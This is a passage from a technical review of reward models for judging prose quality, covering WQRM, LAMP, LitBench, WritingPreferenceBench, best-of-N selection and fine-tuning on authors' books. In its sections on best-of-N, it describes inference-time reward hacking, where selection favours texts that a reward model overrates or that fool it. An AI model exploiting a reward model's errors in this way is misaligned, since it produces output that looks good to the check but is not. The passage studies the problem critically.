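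For each extra point in a passage's WQRM score, the odds that a phrase in it was creative were 30% higher, and the odds that it fitted its context were 33% higher. Pangram's scores predicted neither. At first sight, this is good evidence that WQRM measures quality and not just AI style.

However, the two analyses seem to have used different passages. WQRM's analysis of creativity covered 15,725 judgements and Pangram's 7,430, which is about as many as the human passages alone would supply. The odds of a phrase being creative were 1.7 to 2 times as high in human passages as in OLMo's, so across the full set, any score that put human writing above OLMo's would have predicted creativity. Pangram's score would have done so too, because it separated the two perfectly.

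The analysis of WQRM didn't control for who or what wrote each passage. WQRM's score explained about 2% of the variation in creativity, but in a similar analysis the source of the passage alone also explained about 2%. The result for context is a little harder to explain by source, because phrases by the newer OLMo fitted at least as well as human ones. But phrases by the older OLMo fitted much worse, and if WQRM gave that model's passages low scores, that could account for the link. Repeating the WQRM analysis on the human passages alone would do much to show whether these results depend on the source.

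*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compared WQRM's scores with people's annotations of news articles and web text. The more faults annotators marked in a text, the lower WQRM tended to score it, but the correlation had a magnitude of 0.48 for news and only 0.19 for web text. Correlations with the overall verdict on whether a text was slop were weaker, at 0.25 for news and 0.15 for web text. WQRM's scores reflect some of what these annotators disliked, but they would be a poor substitute for the annotators' judgement, especially on writing unlike the fiction and personal essays in LAMP.

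### When detection is enough

A reward that only penalised AI style might still improve the writing of the models whose text LAMP's editors corrected. Many of the habits that mark those models' text as AI, such as stock phrases, are also faults. In the study of imitated authors, MFA-trained readers didn't know which excerpts were AI. The odds that they would choose a prompted AI excerpt were still about seven times lower if Pangram rated it as certainly AI than if Pangram rated it as certainly human. Measurable features of style, particularly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of that effect.

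Detection stops being useful when AI text no longer has those habits. When models were fine-tuned on an author's books, Pangram flagged only 3% of their excerpts, down from 97%, and MFA-trained readers slightly preferred them to the human ones. A detector would do no better than chance on pairs of these excerpts and human ones, but a good judge of prose would agree with the readers more often than not. Adding these pairs to the benchmark would test whether WQRM can judge quality when there is no AI style to detect.

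The same thing could happen during training. If a policy learned to avoid the phrases that LAMP's editors cut, its drafts might all score well, and WQRM would then have to rank them by qualities it may never have learned to judge.

### What newer judges would be measured on

The published results are from 2025, and current models are far more capable than o3. Running them on WQ would be easy, but the scores would be hard to interpret because these models are very good at working out who wrote a text.

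Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave 72 models one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. GPT-4o got only 55% right. This is surprising because on Synthetic Mirror its preferences separated human from AI text more than 90% of the time. Comparing pairs is easier than judging single documents, and the two tests used different texts, but GPT-4o may also have been responding to a style it couldn't identify when asked directly.

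Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, identified every fully human document in a sample and 96.5% of the fully AI ones, about as well as Pangram. A judge that good at detecting AI text could get nearly every Synthetic Mirror pair right by spotting the AI paragraph and assuming the human one was better. Models showed a strong bias of this kind in the experiment with Raymond Queneau's prose. So a high score on Synthetic Mirror would not show that a new judge had better taste than GPT-4o.

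Style Mimic has a similar problem, because a judge that recognises Joan Didion's prose can pick it over a student's imitation on reputation alone. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the writer of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well, and many of the authors in Style Mimic are at least as famous.

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) looked for this effect in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before grading. The model named the author or the work for four of five passages from famous novels, and gave those four an average of 9.5 out of 10. It gave the fifth, by James Baldwin, an 8. Moëll then wrote imitations of all five authors, which averaged 7.8 over five runs, compared with 9.3 for the originals. This test is like a small version of Style Mimic and has the same weakness, since the imitations were also worse. Recognition can't be the whole explanation,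 because the model lowered its scores when Moëll flattened the rhythm of the famous passages or simplified their structure. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 47.3% on Style Mimic, perhaps because an ordinary paragraph is harder to recognise than the opening of *Beloved*.

Other tests suggest that newer judges have improved but are still far from matching experts. Claude 4 Opus scored 61.0% on WritingPreferenceBench, a different set of writing comparisons, according to *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Tutone and colleagues (2026) and *LitReview Arena* (2026) found that some judges still favour AI prose, though neither study used one of the strongest models as its judge.

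Saakyan and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to find the phrases that professional writers had marked. They scored the models by F1, which is 100 only if a model finds every marked phrase and no others. GPT-5 scored about 41 on original phrases, compared with 10 for random selection, but only about 14 on phrases that didn't fit their context, compared with 2 for random selection. The models were better at finding phrases that writers admired than phrases they would fix, which seriously limits their use for judging drafts.

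Such narrow questions may still be more useful than asking which text is better. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 count original phrases in excerpts by MFA writers and in AI imitations of the same authors. The difference in counts predicted which excerpt experts preferred, with an odds ratio of 1.88. The odds ratio was only 1.24 on a sample of LM Arena pairs, so originality seems to matter less to LM Arena users. The experts usually preferred the human excerpts, so their higher odds ratio may again come partly from telling human and AI writing apart.

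### The retrained version and its scores for famous authors

Chakrabarty and colleagues also wanted to use WQRM to compare AI models with accomplished writers. LAMP lacked wholly human prose, so they added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors and gave each a score of 10. They added another 80 that MFA students had published in magazines such as the *Paris Review* and gave each a 7.5, halfway between an average score of 5 and the maximum. Nobody graded these 180 paragraphs individually. The benchmark results above come from the earlier version, so these scores don't affect them.

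The retrained model scored passages written from the 50 instructions in Style Mimic. Each instruction had a short version of about 30 words and a detailed version of 150 to 200 words that specified much of the passage's content.

| Writer | Median score |
|---|---|
| Award-winning authors | 8.9 |
| MFA students, detailed instructions | 8.6 |
| Newest AI models, detailed instructions | about 7.0 |
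| AI models, short instructions | 4.8 to 6.6 |

The newest models were GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI models are far behind trained writers even when someone else supplies the content. They also say the high scores for all 50 authors show that the reward model generalises, since it had trained on only five of them.

The test is partly circular because its 50 authors include the five in the training data. The model was trained to give those five authors' prose a 10, so its high scores for them partly reflect that training. The overlap probably doesn't affect the median much, since it involves only five of the 50 passages if each author supplied one.

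The labels cause a bigger problem, because a model could fit much of the new data by learning to give human writing a high score, whatever its quality. Every wholly human paragraph in the training data had a score of at least 7.5, while the AI drafts averaged around 5. The data included no bad human prose and no AI draft that readers had judged as good as an award-winning author's work.

The medians are what such a model would produce. Suppose it could tell that a passage was human but not how good it was. Training with squared error would push its score towards the average of the human labels, which is

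(100 × 10 + 80 × 7.5) / 180 = 8.9.

The retrained model gave the award-winning authors 8.9 and the students 8.6, even though the students' label in training was 7.5. The scores may be close by coincidence, and the students were imitating award-winning authors, which might have raised their scores. But the results give little reason to think that the model distinguishes a great writer from a competent one.

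Detailed instructions raised WQRM's scores for the newest models' writing to about 7.0, which suggests that WQRM responds to specific content, as LAMP's editors did. But the details came from a published passage, so they may also have made the AI text sound more human.

The ranking of people above prompted AI models is probably right for models of that period, since MFA-trained readers ranked them the same way. WQRM's scores add little to those readers' judgement, and the size of the gap depends on the researchers' choice of 10 and 7.5. A simple check would be to have WQRM score clumsy paragraphs written by amateurs. It would give them lower scores if it had learned to judge prose, but would also give them about 8.9 if it had learned only to recognise human writing.

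## Using the reward to choose among revisions

WQRM can be useful even if it can't identify great literature. If it reliably scores the best of several revisions of a draft highest, a developer can generate many and keep the top-scoring one. Chakrabarty and colleagues built a system that does this, then asked nine professional writers whether the chosen revisions were better.

### How the system edits a draft

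The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the edits recorded in LAMP's training set. Each fine-tuned model lists the spans in a draft paragraph that need work and labels each with a fault. It then proposes a replacement for each span and inserts it into the paragraph.

In one training example, about a couple watching an ultrasound scan, the phrase "the soft hum of machinery filling the silence" is labeled awkward. In the revision, the hum fills the room "with an unfamiliar yet gentle melody", which is arguably no better. A model that learns from edits like this will produce some weak revisions, which is a good reason to generate several and choose among them.

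The system samples 20 revisions of each draft. The model picks its words partly at random, so it may mark different spans each time and fix them in different ways. WQRM scores all 20 revisions and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N selection.

One draft, which WQRM scored 3.30, describes a writer handing a first novel to their father, who predicts a great career. It ends by calling the father's belief "a compass, gently reminding me of where I've been". A random revision, which scored 4.43, keeps the compass image and adds, "I wish I could send him an update." The selected revision, which scored 6.84, drops the compass, is about a third shorter than the draft, and ends, "I swear I can still hear him now." The experts ranked the three versions in the same order.

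The selected revision also mentions "how much death loomed over me", which nothing in the draft suggests. WQRM's only input is the paragraph it is scoring, so it can't penalise an invented fact. This limitation would matter in a real memoir or a product description.

### The test with nine writers

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote 50 drafts, from 90 instructions in all. The researchers based the fiction instructions on literary passages, the non-fiction ones on news articles, and the marketing ones on products recommended by the review site Wirecutter. Each set contained the first draft, the selected revision and a random revision. Three of the nine writers ranked each set, giving 300 rankings. The researchers recruited the writers through MFA mailing lists and paid them $100 for every ten sets.

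| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Revision with the highest WQRM score | 1.58 |
| Random revision | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

The averages should add up to 6 but come to 5.93, perhaps because some texts shared a rank.

Selection seems to have helped more than editing did. The random revision ranked only 0.17 better than the draft, which could be chance with 100 drafts. The selected revision ranked another 0.51 better, which is hard to attribute to chance. The test may understate the benefit of selection, because the researchers discarded every revision that WQRM scored below the draft before they picked the random one. Without that filter, a random revision might have ranked no better than the draft.

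Experts agreed with WQRM on 66% of comparisons, and on 72.2% when the two scores differed by more than one point. The filter also affects these figures, because once it has removed the low-scoring revisions, WQRM always ranks the selected revision first, the random revision second and the draft last. A judge that always put revisions above drafts would get some of the same agreement without assessing the prose.

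The fairest test of WQRM is therefore the comparison between the selected revision and the random one. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't report a separate figure for it, but it can be estimated from the average ranks. If the rankings follow the Bradley-Terry formula, experts preferred the selected revision to the random one about 67% of the time, the selected revision to the draft about 73% of the time, and the random revision to the draft about 57% of the time. These estimates average 66%, which matches the reported agreement. An estimated 67% is respectable for a reward that has to predict the choices of individual experts, who often disagree with each other.

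The selected revision had the best average rank in all three kinds of writing and for both models. Its lead was clearer in fiction than in non-fiction, and clearer for GPT-4o's drafts than for Llama's. The researchers suggest that this is because WQRM's training data was mostly fiction and contained no text by Llama. The first explanation is plausible, but the second conflicts with their description of LAMP, which they say includes drafts by Llama. The selected revision's lead in marketing is encouraging because LAMP contains no writing about products.

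None of the sets included a professional's revision, so this test doesn't show whether selection closed the gap found in the earlier ranking test, where experts preferred the writers' edits to the AI's. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't think it did, and describe the output as nowhere near expert quality. The judges also came from the same kind of programme as LAMP's editors, so they probably shared much of the taste that WQRM had learned.

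### What a gap between two scores means

Experts preferred the text with the higher WQRM score more often when the gap between the two scores was larger. When the gap was 0.5 points or less, an individual expert preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time. When it was more than 3 points, the figure was 80%. The majority choice of three experts matched WQRM's ranking more often than an individual's choice did. Chakrabarty and colleagues call WQRM well calibrated because agreement rose with the score gap. This is a looser use of the term, which usually applies to probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days when they predict an 80% chance of rain, but WQRM gives points instead of probabilities.

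If WQRM's points were Bradley-Terry points, a gap of 3 would predict 95% agreement. But WQRM learned its scores from editors' grades, not from how often one text beats another, so a point has no fixed meaning in terms of preference. A developer can correct for this by shrinking the gap before using the formula:

P(expert prefers the higher-scoring text) ≈ sigmoid(0.46 × gap).

This gives 80% for a gap of 3 and 61% for a gap of 1. The 0.46 is only a rough fit to the published figures, and a developer would need to measure it again for other kinds of writing.

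Small gaps matter most, because the top few of 20 revisions are likely to have similar scores. If the 20 scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top two will differ by about 0.46 points on average, and an expert would prefer the higher-scoring one only about 55% of the time. WQRM can find one of the better revisions, but it can't reliably find the best. Gaps above 3 points may also be rare among finished texts, since most of the news articles and web pages in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* scored between 5.5 and 7.5.

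Agreement may also have risen with the gap because experts simply prefer edited text. In every set, the widest gap is between the selected revision and the draft, since it is the sum of the other two. Pairs with gaps above 3 points therefore probably include many that compare the selected revision with the draft, while pairs with small gaps more often involve the random revision. A preference for edited text would then make agreement rise with the gap even if the size of the gap were unrelated to quality. Measuring agreement only on pairs of revisions would show how much of the rise is due to this preference.

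### Scoring one edit at a time

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether WQRM responds to small changes. They started with the unedited versions of paragraphs from LAMP's test set, which had about eight edits each. They then applied the edits one by one and scored the paragraph with WQRM after each step. The median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, even though they had trained WQRM only on unedited and fully edited paragraphs.

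WQRM's scores usually move in the right direction as an expert works through a paragraph, but that doesn't mean it can judge a single edit. The median can rise while many individual scores fall, and a score gap of 0.2 is in the range where experts agreed with WQRM only 55% of the time. The researchers also report no comparison with bad edits, so a score that rose whenever someone removed a typical AI phrase, whatever replaced it, might have produced the same result.

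### Selection among whole stories

WQRM's success with paragraphs doesn't seem to extend to long stories. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can pick the best of four stories, which average about 3,000 words. WQRM picked correctly 24.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 66.3%, though the labels may have inflated its score somewhat, since other language models proposed many of them before people checked them.

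In 509 of the test's 1,133 sets, the story labelled best was by a person and the other three were by AI. A judge that always picked the human story in these sets would score at least 45% overall, so WQRM must often have failed to pick it, even though it was nearly perfect on Synthetic Mirror. The human stories came from an online writing forum rather than the *New Yorker*, so WQRM may have scored their prose lower. The stories' length may also have contributed to the misses, because WQRM was trained only on paragraphs.

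A reward model trained on stories can do better. Xia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked each set. Different reward models then each picked a story from the set, and the model whose pick people had ranked higher won. The researchers' own model, StoryReward, lost fewer than 30% of these comparisons. This shows that it selects better than its rivals, but not how much better its picks were than a random story. Fein and colleagues also report that, in an online study, their trained reward models ranked newly generated stories in a way that matched people's preferences more closely.

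Selecting by reward can favour a surface feature of the writing. The stories StoryReward selected tended to mix ordinary sentences with very short or very long ones, and this tendency was 11.8% stronger than in the stories labelled best, by a standard statistical measure. Xia and colleagues suspect that the model learned from human-written stories to treat uneven sentence length as a sign of quality. A developer who always keeps the highest-scoring of 16 candidates would get more of that unevenness, whether or not it suits the story.

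### How far selection can move a model

Selection limits the damage that such a quirk can do. Suppose the editing model writes a certain overly ornate revision once in a million attempts. The chance that it appears among 20 attempts is about 1 in 50,000, so the system can't return it more often than that, even if WQRM gives it a perfect 10. In general, best-of-N can make a text at most N times as likely, while training on the reward has no such cap.

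The average movement away from the original model also has a limit. Measured as KL divergence, it is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 20, this is 3.00 − 0.95, or about 2.05 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's samples that a given text outscores. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, the density of u is N × u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 samples must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-N samples, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/N, which gives the formula.

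Researchers used to treat this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model can write only two texts, each with probability one half. Best-of-20 almost always returns the better text, whose probability has only doubled, so the divergence is about log 2, or 0.69. The formula is nearly exact for paragraphs because a model hardly ever writes the same paragraph twice.

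The bound grows slowly, reaching 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. Reinforcement learning builds each change on the last, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a drift penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. But they warn against using KL to compare the two methods, because a model can change a great deal in ways that don't affect the reward. When they compared the methods at equal reward-model scores, true quality followed a similar course in both, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. So selection seems to be safer mainly because it optimizes the reward less strongly.

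It still exploits some errors. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-scoring revision is likely to be one that WQRM overrates. If quality and error both follow bell curves and are independent, then on average

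true advantage = score advantage × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, a revision that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better.

Drawing more samples can lower quality if the highest scores go to texts that fool the reward model, a possibility this formula leaves out. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) both report that accuracy on mathematics problems rose and then fell. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested only N = 20, so their results don't show whether WQRM has such a turning point. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best N needs a sample of true scores, which for prose would mean paying experts to grade revisions.

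### What selection misses and what it costs

Best-of-N can only choose from the texts the model samples. If the model writes a very good revision once in 1,000 attempts, 20 samples have a 2% chance of including one, and a 50% chance takes about 700 samples. This limit matters most for edits that add telling detail, which models do badly. If a model almost never writes such details, best-of-N will rarely produce one, even with a perfect reward.

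Huang and colleagues prove that this problem gets worse when the reward is inaccurate. For any selection method, there are cases where the result falls short of the ideal by at least

¼ × √C × ε,

where ε is the reward model's typical error. If there is one ideal text, C is 1 divided by the probability that the model writes it. With an error of 1 point and an ideal text that the model writes once in 100 attempts, the shortfall can be 2.5 points, however many samples the developer draws.

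Selection also has to accept or reject each revision as a whole. Suppose a draft has eight faults, and each revision has a 50% chance of fixing any one of them well. The chance that at least one of 20 revisions fixes all eight is only about 7.5%. A system that chose the best fix for each fault separately could combine fixes from different revisions. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* offers some support for this approach, reporting that revising one span after another often produced a better answer than any the model wrote directly. But people had marked the spans in that study. Doing the same automatically would require WQRM to score single edits, and its scores are least reliable when the differences are that small.

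Generating a revision also takes more compute than generating a draft, because the model lists the weak spans, repeats them beside their replacements, and writes out the whole paragraph again. If it marks half of the paragraph, it writes about 2.5 times the draft's length, so 20 revisions take about as much compute to generate as 50 drafts. Scoring them with WQRM adds little because it is small and reads each revision once. Using an LLM judge instead, and averaging several gradings to reduce noise, would take much more compute. Grading N candidates M times takes M × N calls (*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, 2026), so grading 20 revisions five times each would take 100.

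Each extra revision also brings less benefit than the last. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 revisions will score about 1.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of 40 about 2.2. Doubling the number of revisions raises the winning score by only 0.3 standard deviations, and some of that increase will be scoring error.

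## Rewards built from other human judgements

Professional editing is expensive, so WQRM was trained on only 1,000 edited paragraphs. Other judgements of writing are plentiful and free to collect. Members of r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, have posted more than a million stories in response to prompts, and they vote for the ones they like. Fein and colleagues built *LitBench* from those votes.

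*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) used trained annotators' scores of AI writing to make a test called WritingPreferenceBench. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from the instructions, counting an answer as worse if the model that wrote it saw fewer of the user's requirements. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a model on authors' complete books, without using a reward.

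| Source | Who judges | Amount | What differs between the better and worse text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | Professional writers | 1,282 edited paragraphs | Some phrases and sentences |
| LitBench | Reddit users | 43,827 pairs for training, 2,480 for testing | The whole story |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 11 trained annotators | 1,800 pairs, for testing | The whole text |
| W²Bench | Nobody | 550 sets of five answers, for testing | How many requirements the model saw |
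| Authors' books | Nobody | Complete works of 30 authors | There is no worse text |

### What votes teach

A vote count reflects more than quality. A story posted soon after the prompt has more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. Each story also needed at least 10 votes, and the two counts had to differ by at least 25%. In the pairs that remained, the longer story had more votes 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until the longer story had more votes in half of them.

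This filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on the LitBench test. One trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length balancing reached 70% and usually chose the longer story.

With all the filters, the best reward model, a scalar model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, picked the story with more votes 78% of the time. A Llama of that size scored 58% without the reward training. The best judge without such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so newer judges may match the reward model.

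The researchers also found that winning stories more often dwelt on a character's inner thoughts, contained jokes about storytelling, or had witty dialogue, while losing stories more often contained long explanations of an invented world. A model could learn little about such features from LAMP, because LAMP's editors worked on single paragraphs and mostly replaced phrases.

The reverse is also true. Fein and colleagues ran their best model on the WQ benchmark, where its results look very different from those of the combined WQRM:

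| Part of the benchmark | Trained on votes | WQRM, trained on edits |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror (published author or AI) | 50.2% | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice (*New Yorker* and AI stories) | 47.2% | 80.6% |
| LAMP (drafts and edited versions) | 47.8% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic (published author or student) | 66.8% | 67.3% |
| LM Arena (two AI responses) | 53.8% | 51.0% |

The vote-trained model learned from stories that all date from before 2023, so people wrote nearly all of them. It could not learn from these stories that the habits of AI prose are faults, and it did no better than guessing on Synthetic Mirror. It also did not score edited paragraphs higher than their drafts.

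Yet the model trained on Reddit votes matched WQRM on Style Mimic, the only part in which people wrote both texts. Learning the skill tested there evidently doesn't require expert edits.

Votes on human stories may be a poor guide to the quality of AI stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowd workers to compare the stories that the reward model ranked best and worst. The workers chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 64 are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, so this result is weak even given how little ordinary readers agree.

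Xia and colleagues collected an even larger set of 100,000 pairs for StoryReward. Some came from readers' preferences. For others, a language model rewrote a human story, and the researchers labelled the original as better. This is like a LAMP edit in reverse, since the premise stays the same while the prose presumably gets worse. But the preferred version in these rewritten pairs is always the human one, so a reward model could learn simply to prefer human writing.

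### Why two studies disagree about reasoning

Fein and colleagues also trained generative reward models. One that named the better story immediately was about as accurate as the scalar model, but accuracy fell to 72% when they trained it to write out its reasons first. In contrast, Ying and colleagues found that reward models that reason did best on WritingPreferenceBench, with 81.8% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for scalar reward models and 53.9% for untrained LLM judges. They suggest that judging subjective quality may require reasoning.

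To build the test, Ying and colleagues had 20 models write five answers to each instruction, in genres ranging from poetry to product manuals. They removed answers with obvious errors, and annotators with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair of answers entered the test only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

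The 81.8% is the English score of a single model, and the other two reasoning models did much worse:

| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, best scalar model | 62.6% | 55.6% |

The 52.7% for scalar models, by contrast, is an average over four models and both languages. The same average for the reasoning models is 64.6%, which reduces their advantage from 29 points to 12. One of the four scalar models, AceMath, was built for mathematics. Seven of its eight English genre scores are identical to those of Skywork-Gemma, a much larger model. This looks like a copying error.

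The texts also differ in length more than the description "length-matched" suggests. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the others 840, though the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. Ying and colleagues don't report how a judge that always chose the longer text would score, so it's hard to tell how much of the top score comes from a preference for length.

Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy among untrained judges. But they classified DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, as a standard model, so this comparison isn't very informative either.

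Fein and colleagues' result is better evidence, because they trained the same kind of model on the same pairs with and without reasons. However, it may apply only to models trained to imitate another model's reasons. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons their model learned from, and it picks the story with more votes only 70% of the time. A model trained to imitate GPT-4.1's reasons may also reproduce its preferences, and 72% is close to GPT-4.1's score. The gap also narrowed with size, as larger reasoning models reached 74%.

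RM-R1 was trained differently. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that training for models of this kind mostly rewards them for reaching the right verdict. The paper points out that with only two texts to choose from, bad reasoning often leads to the right verdict by luck, and training then reinforces that reasoning.

Their remedy was to reward good critiques as well as correct verdicts. They started with 12,000 pairs for which people had written critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. A second model learned from the human critiques to list the points a judge should raise about a given pair. It then checked the judge's critique against the list and calculated

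critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where m is the number of points the critique gets right, u the number it leaves out, and e the number it gets wrong. A critique that gets three points right, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge earns this bonus only if it also picks the right text.

The table shows how two judges did on LitBench after different kinds of training.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
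|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 67.0% |
| Imitating human critiques | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Reward for the verdict and the critique | 65.7% | 69.6% |

Imitation lowered accuracy here too, perhaps partly because the critiques were about a different subject, chatbot answers. Rewarding the critique helped both judges. It also raised Gemma's accuracy on the LM Arena part of the WQ benchmark to 65.2%, compared with 59.6% for o3 and 51.0% for WQRM.

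These results show that better reasoning beats worse reasoning, but the study didn't include a judge trained to answer without a critique. None of its judges came near the 78% that Fein and colleagues reached without reasoning, though they trained their judges only on stories. RM-R1's 14-billion-parameter version scored 65.1% on LitBench, well below Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Other recent work provides little evidence that reasoning helps. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models handle varied preferences, scalar models maintained their performance on writing while generative ones got worse, perhaps because the long texts distracted them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that RRM-7B, another reasoning reward model, scored only 44.7% on WritingPreferenceBench. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026)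 reports that judges that answer immediately work better for training creative-writing models than judges that reason first. But it measured quality with another judge that answers immediately, and cautions that the two may simply share preferences.

A developer with plenty of preference labels therefore has no good reason yet to use reasoning. Reasoning may be more useful when labels are scarce or when someone needs to inspect the verdict, but only if the reasons are checked during training.

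### Labels from missing requirements

Ren and colleagues made labels without using readers. They took writing instructions with five requirements, such as a word limit or a particular tone, and had DeepSeek-R1 answer each one. They then removed requirements at random, one at a time, and had it answer again after each removal until only one requirement was left. An answer written to meet all five requirements should satisfy the full instruction better than one written to meet three. They named the resulting test W²Bench.

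They made training pairs in the same way and trained a scalar model with the Bradley-Terry formula. It put 97.3% of pairs in the expected order, close to the 97.9% for human annotators. Without special training, a 7-billion-parameter judge scored about 93% and a 72-billion-parameter judge about 97%, so a large model can do this job without that training.

Training with the reward also raised a small model's score on WritingBench from 57.0 to 64.4, compared with 62.1 when an untrained judge of the same size supplied the reward. But WritingBench relies on an LLM judge and partly measures whether answers follow requirements, so the gain doesn't show that the prose got better.

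A reward for meeting requirements would complement WQRM, whose input doesn't include the request. In the ferryman scene, the requirements reward could check for the thermos, while WQRM could score how well the writer describes it.

### Fine-tuning on an author's books

In the second stage of their study of imitated authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors among the 50 and split the books into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the original passages from these descriptions. For example, one description is of a narrator who buys coffee at a 24-hour shop, takes sleeping pills and loses track of time. The target text is Ottessa Moshfegh's paragraph from *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*.

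Each fine-tuned model wrote a new version of one scene, and the researchers had kept the author's original out of the fine-tuning data. They paired the model's version with each of three MFA writers' versions. Three MFA-trained readers and 21 general readers judged each of the 90 pairs without knowing who had written which version.

| Share choosing the AI excerpt | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
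| MFA-trained readers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| MFA-trained readers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The experts' new preference on quality is slight. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 63%, and it is based on only 30 AI excerpts. The prompted excerpts also came from three models and covered all 50 authors, so the columns aren't exactly comparable. But in an author-by-author comparison of the two methods, fine-tuning raised the AI's share on quality for 24 of the 30 authors. Fine-tuning didn't help more for authors with more published work, and the median cost per author was $81.

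*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* includes two imitations of the novelist Marilynne Robinson. The MFA writer's begins, "Sometimes I wonder about the difference between craving something and fulfillment," and the fine-tuned model's begins, "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing." An expert who preferred the AI version praised the rhythm of a later sentence beginning "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking", and thought the rhythm took longer to settle in the human version.

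The AI may have done well on that scene partly because GPT-4o had already been trained on Robinson's novels. Leaving a passage out of the fine-tuning data doesn't remove what the model learned from it earlier. The researchers checked that the excerpts shared little exact wording with the originals, but a close paraphrase could pass that check.

### What the reversal changes

Given the fine-tuning result, Chakrabarty and colleagues' earlier conclusion that AI models are far behind trained writers applies only to prompted models. The LAMP drafts likewise show how GPT-4o writes by default, not the best it can do. Clichés helped explain why MFA-trained readers disliked writing from prompted models, but not how they judged writing from fine-tuned ones.

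The result doesn't show that AI can match trained writers in general. The excerpts were short, and the instructions described the scene in detail, often down to its images, so there was much less need for invention. The MFA writers were imitating someone else, and nobody compared the AI's excerpts with what those writers produce in their own voices. The experts also had doubts about their own choices. After learning which excerpts were AI, one admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability".

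Still, a model can learn things from books that it can't learn from edits. A LAMP editor fixes the worst phrases in an AI paragraph but leaves its structure and most of its rhythm. A novelist writes every sentence, and decides how long it runs, what the narrator notices and what goes unsaid. This may be why Pangram rarely flagged the fine-tuned models' excerpts as AI.

A voice can depend on features an editor would normally correct. One general reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long", but long sentences are a hallmark of Wallace's style. LAMP's editors marked run-on sentences as a fault, so a reward trained on their edits might penalize a good Wallace imitation.

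Training on books has its own drawbacks. Books contain no bad examples, so a model that imitates them doesn't learn which of its 16 drafts is best. Imitating each author also requires a separate model. The researchers, one of whom is a copyright scholar, argue that fine-tuning a model on an author's books to imitate that author should not count as fair use in the United States. A developer could avoid that problem by using licensed books, or by training a model for a writer on that writer's own work.

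### Matching the source to the job

Expert edits are well suited to training tools that polish a paragraph. An edited paragraph keeps most of the original's content, so a thousand of them were enough for WQRM to learn a good deal about faulty phrases.

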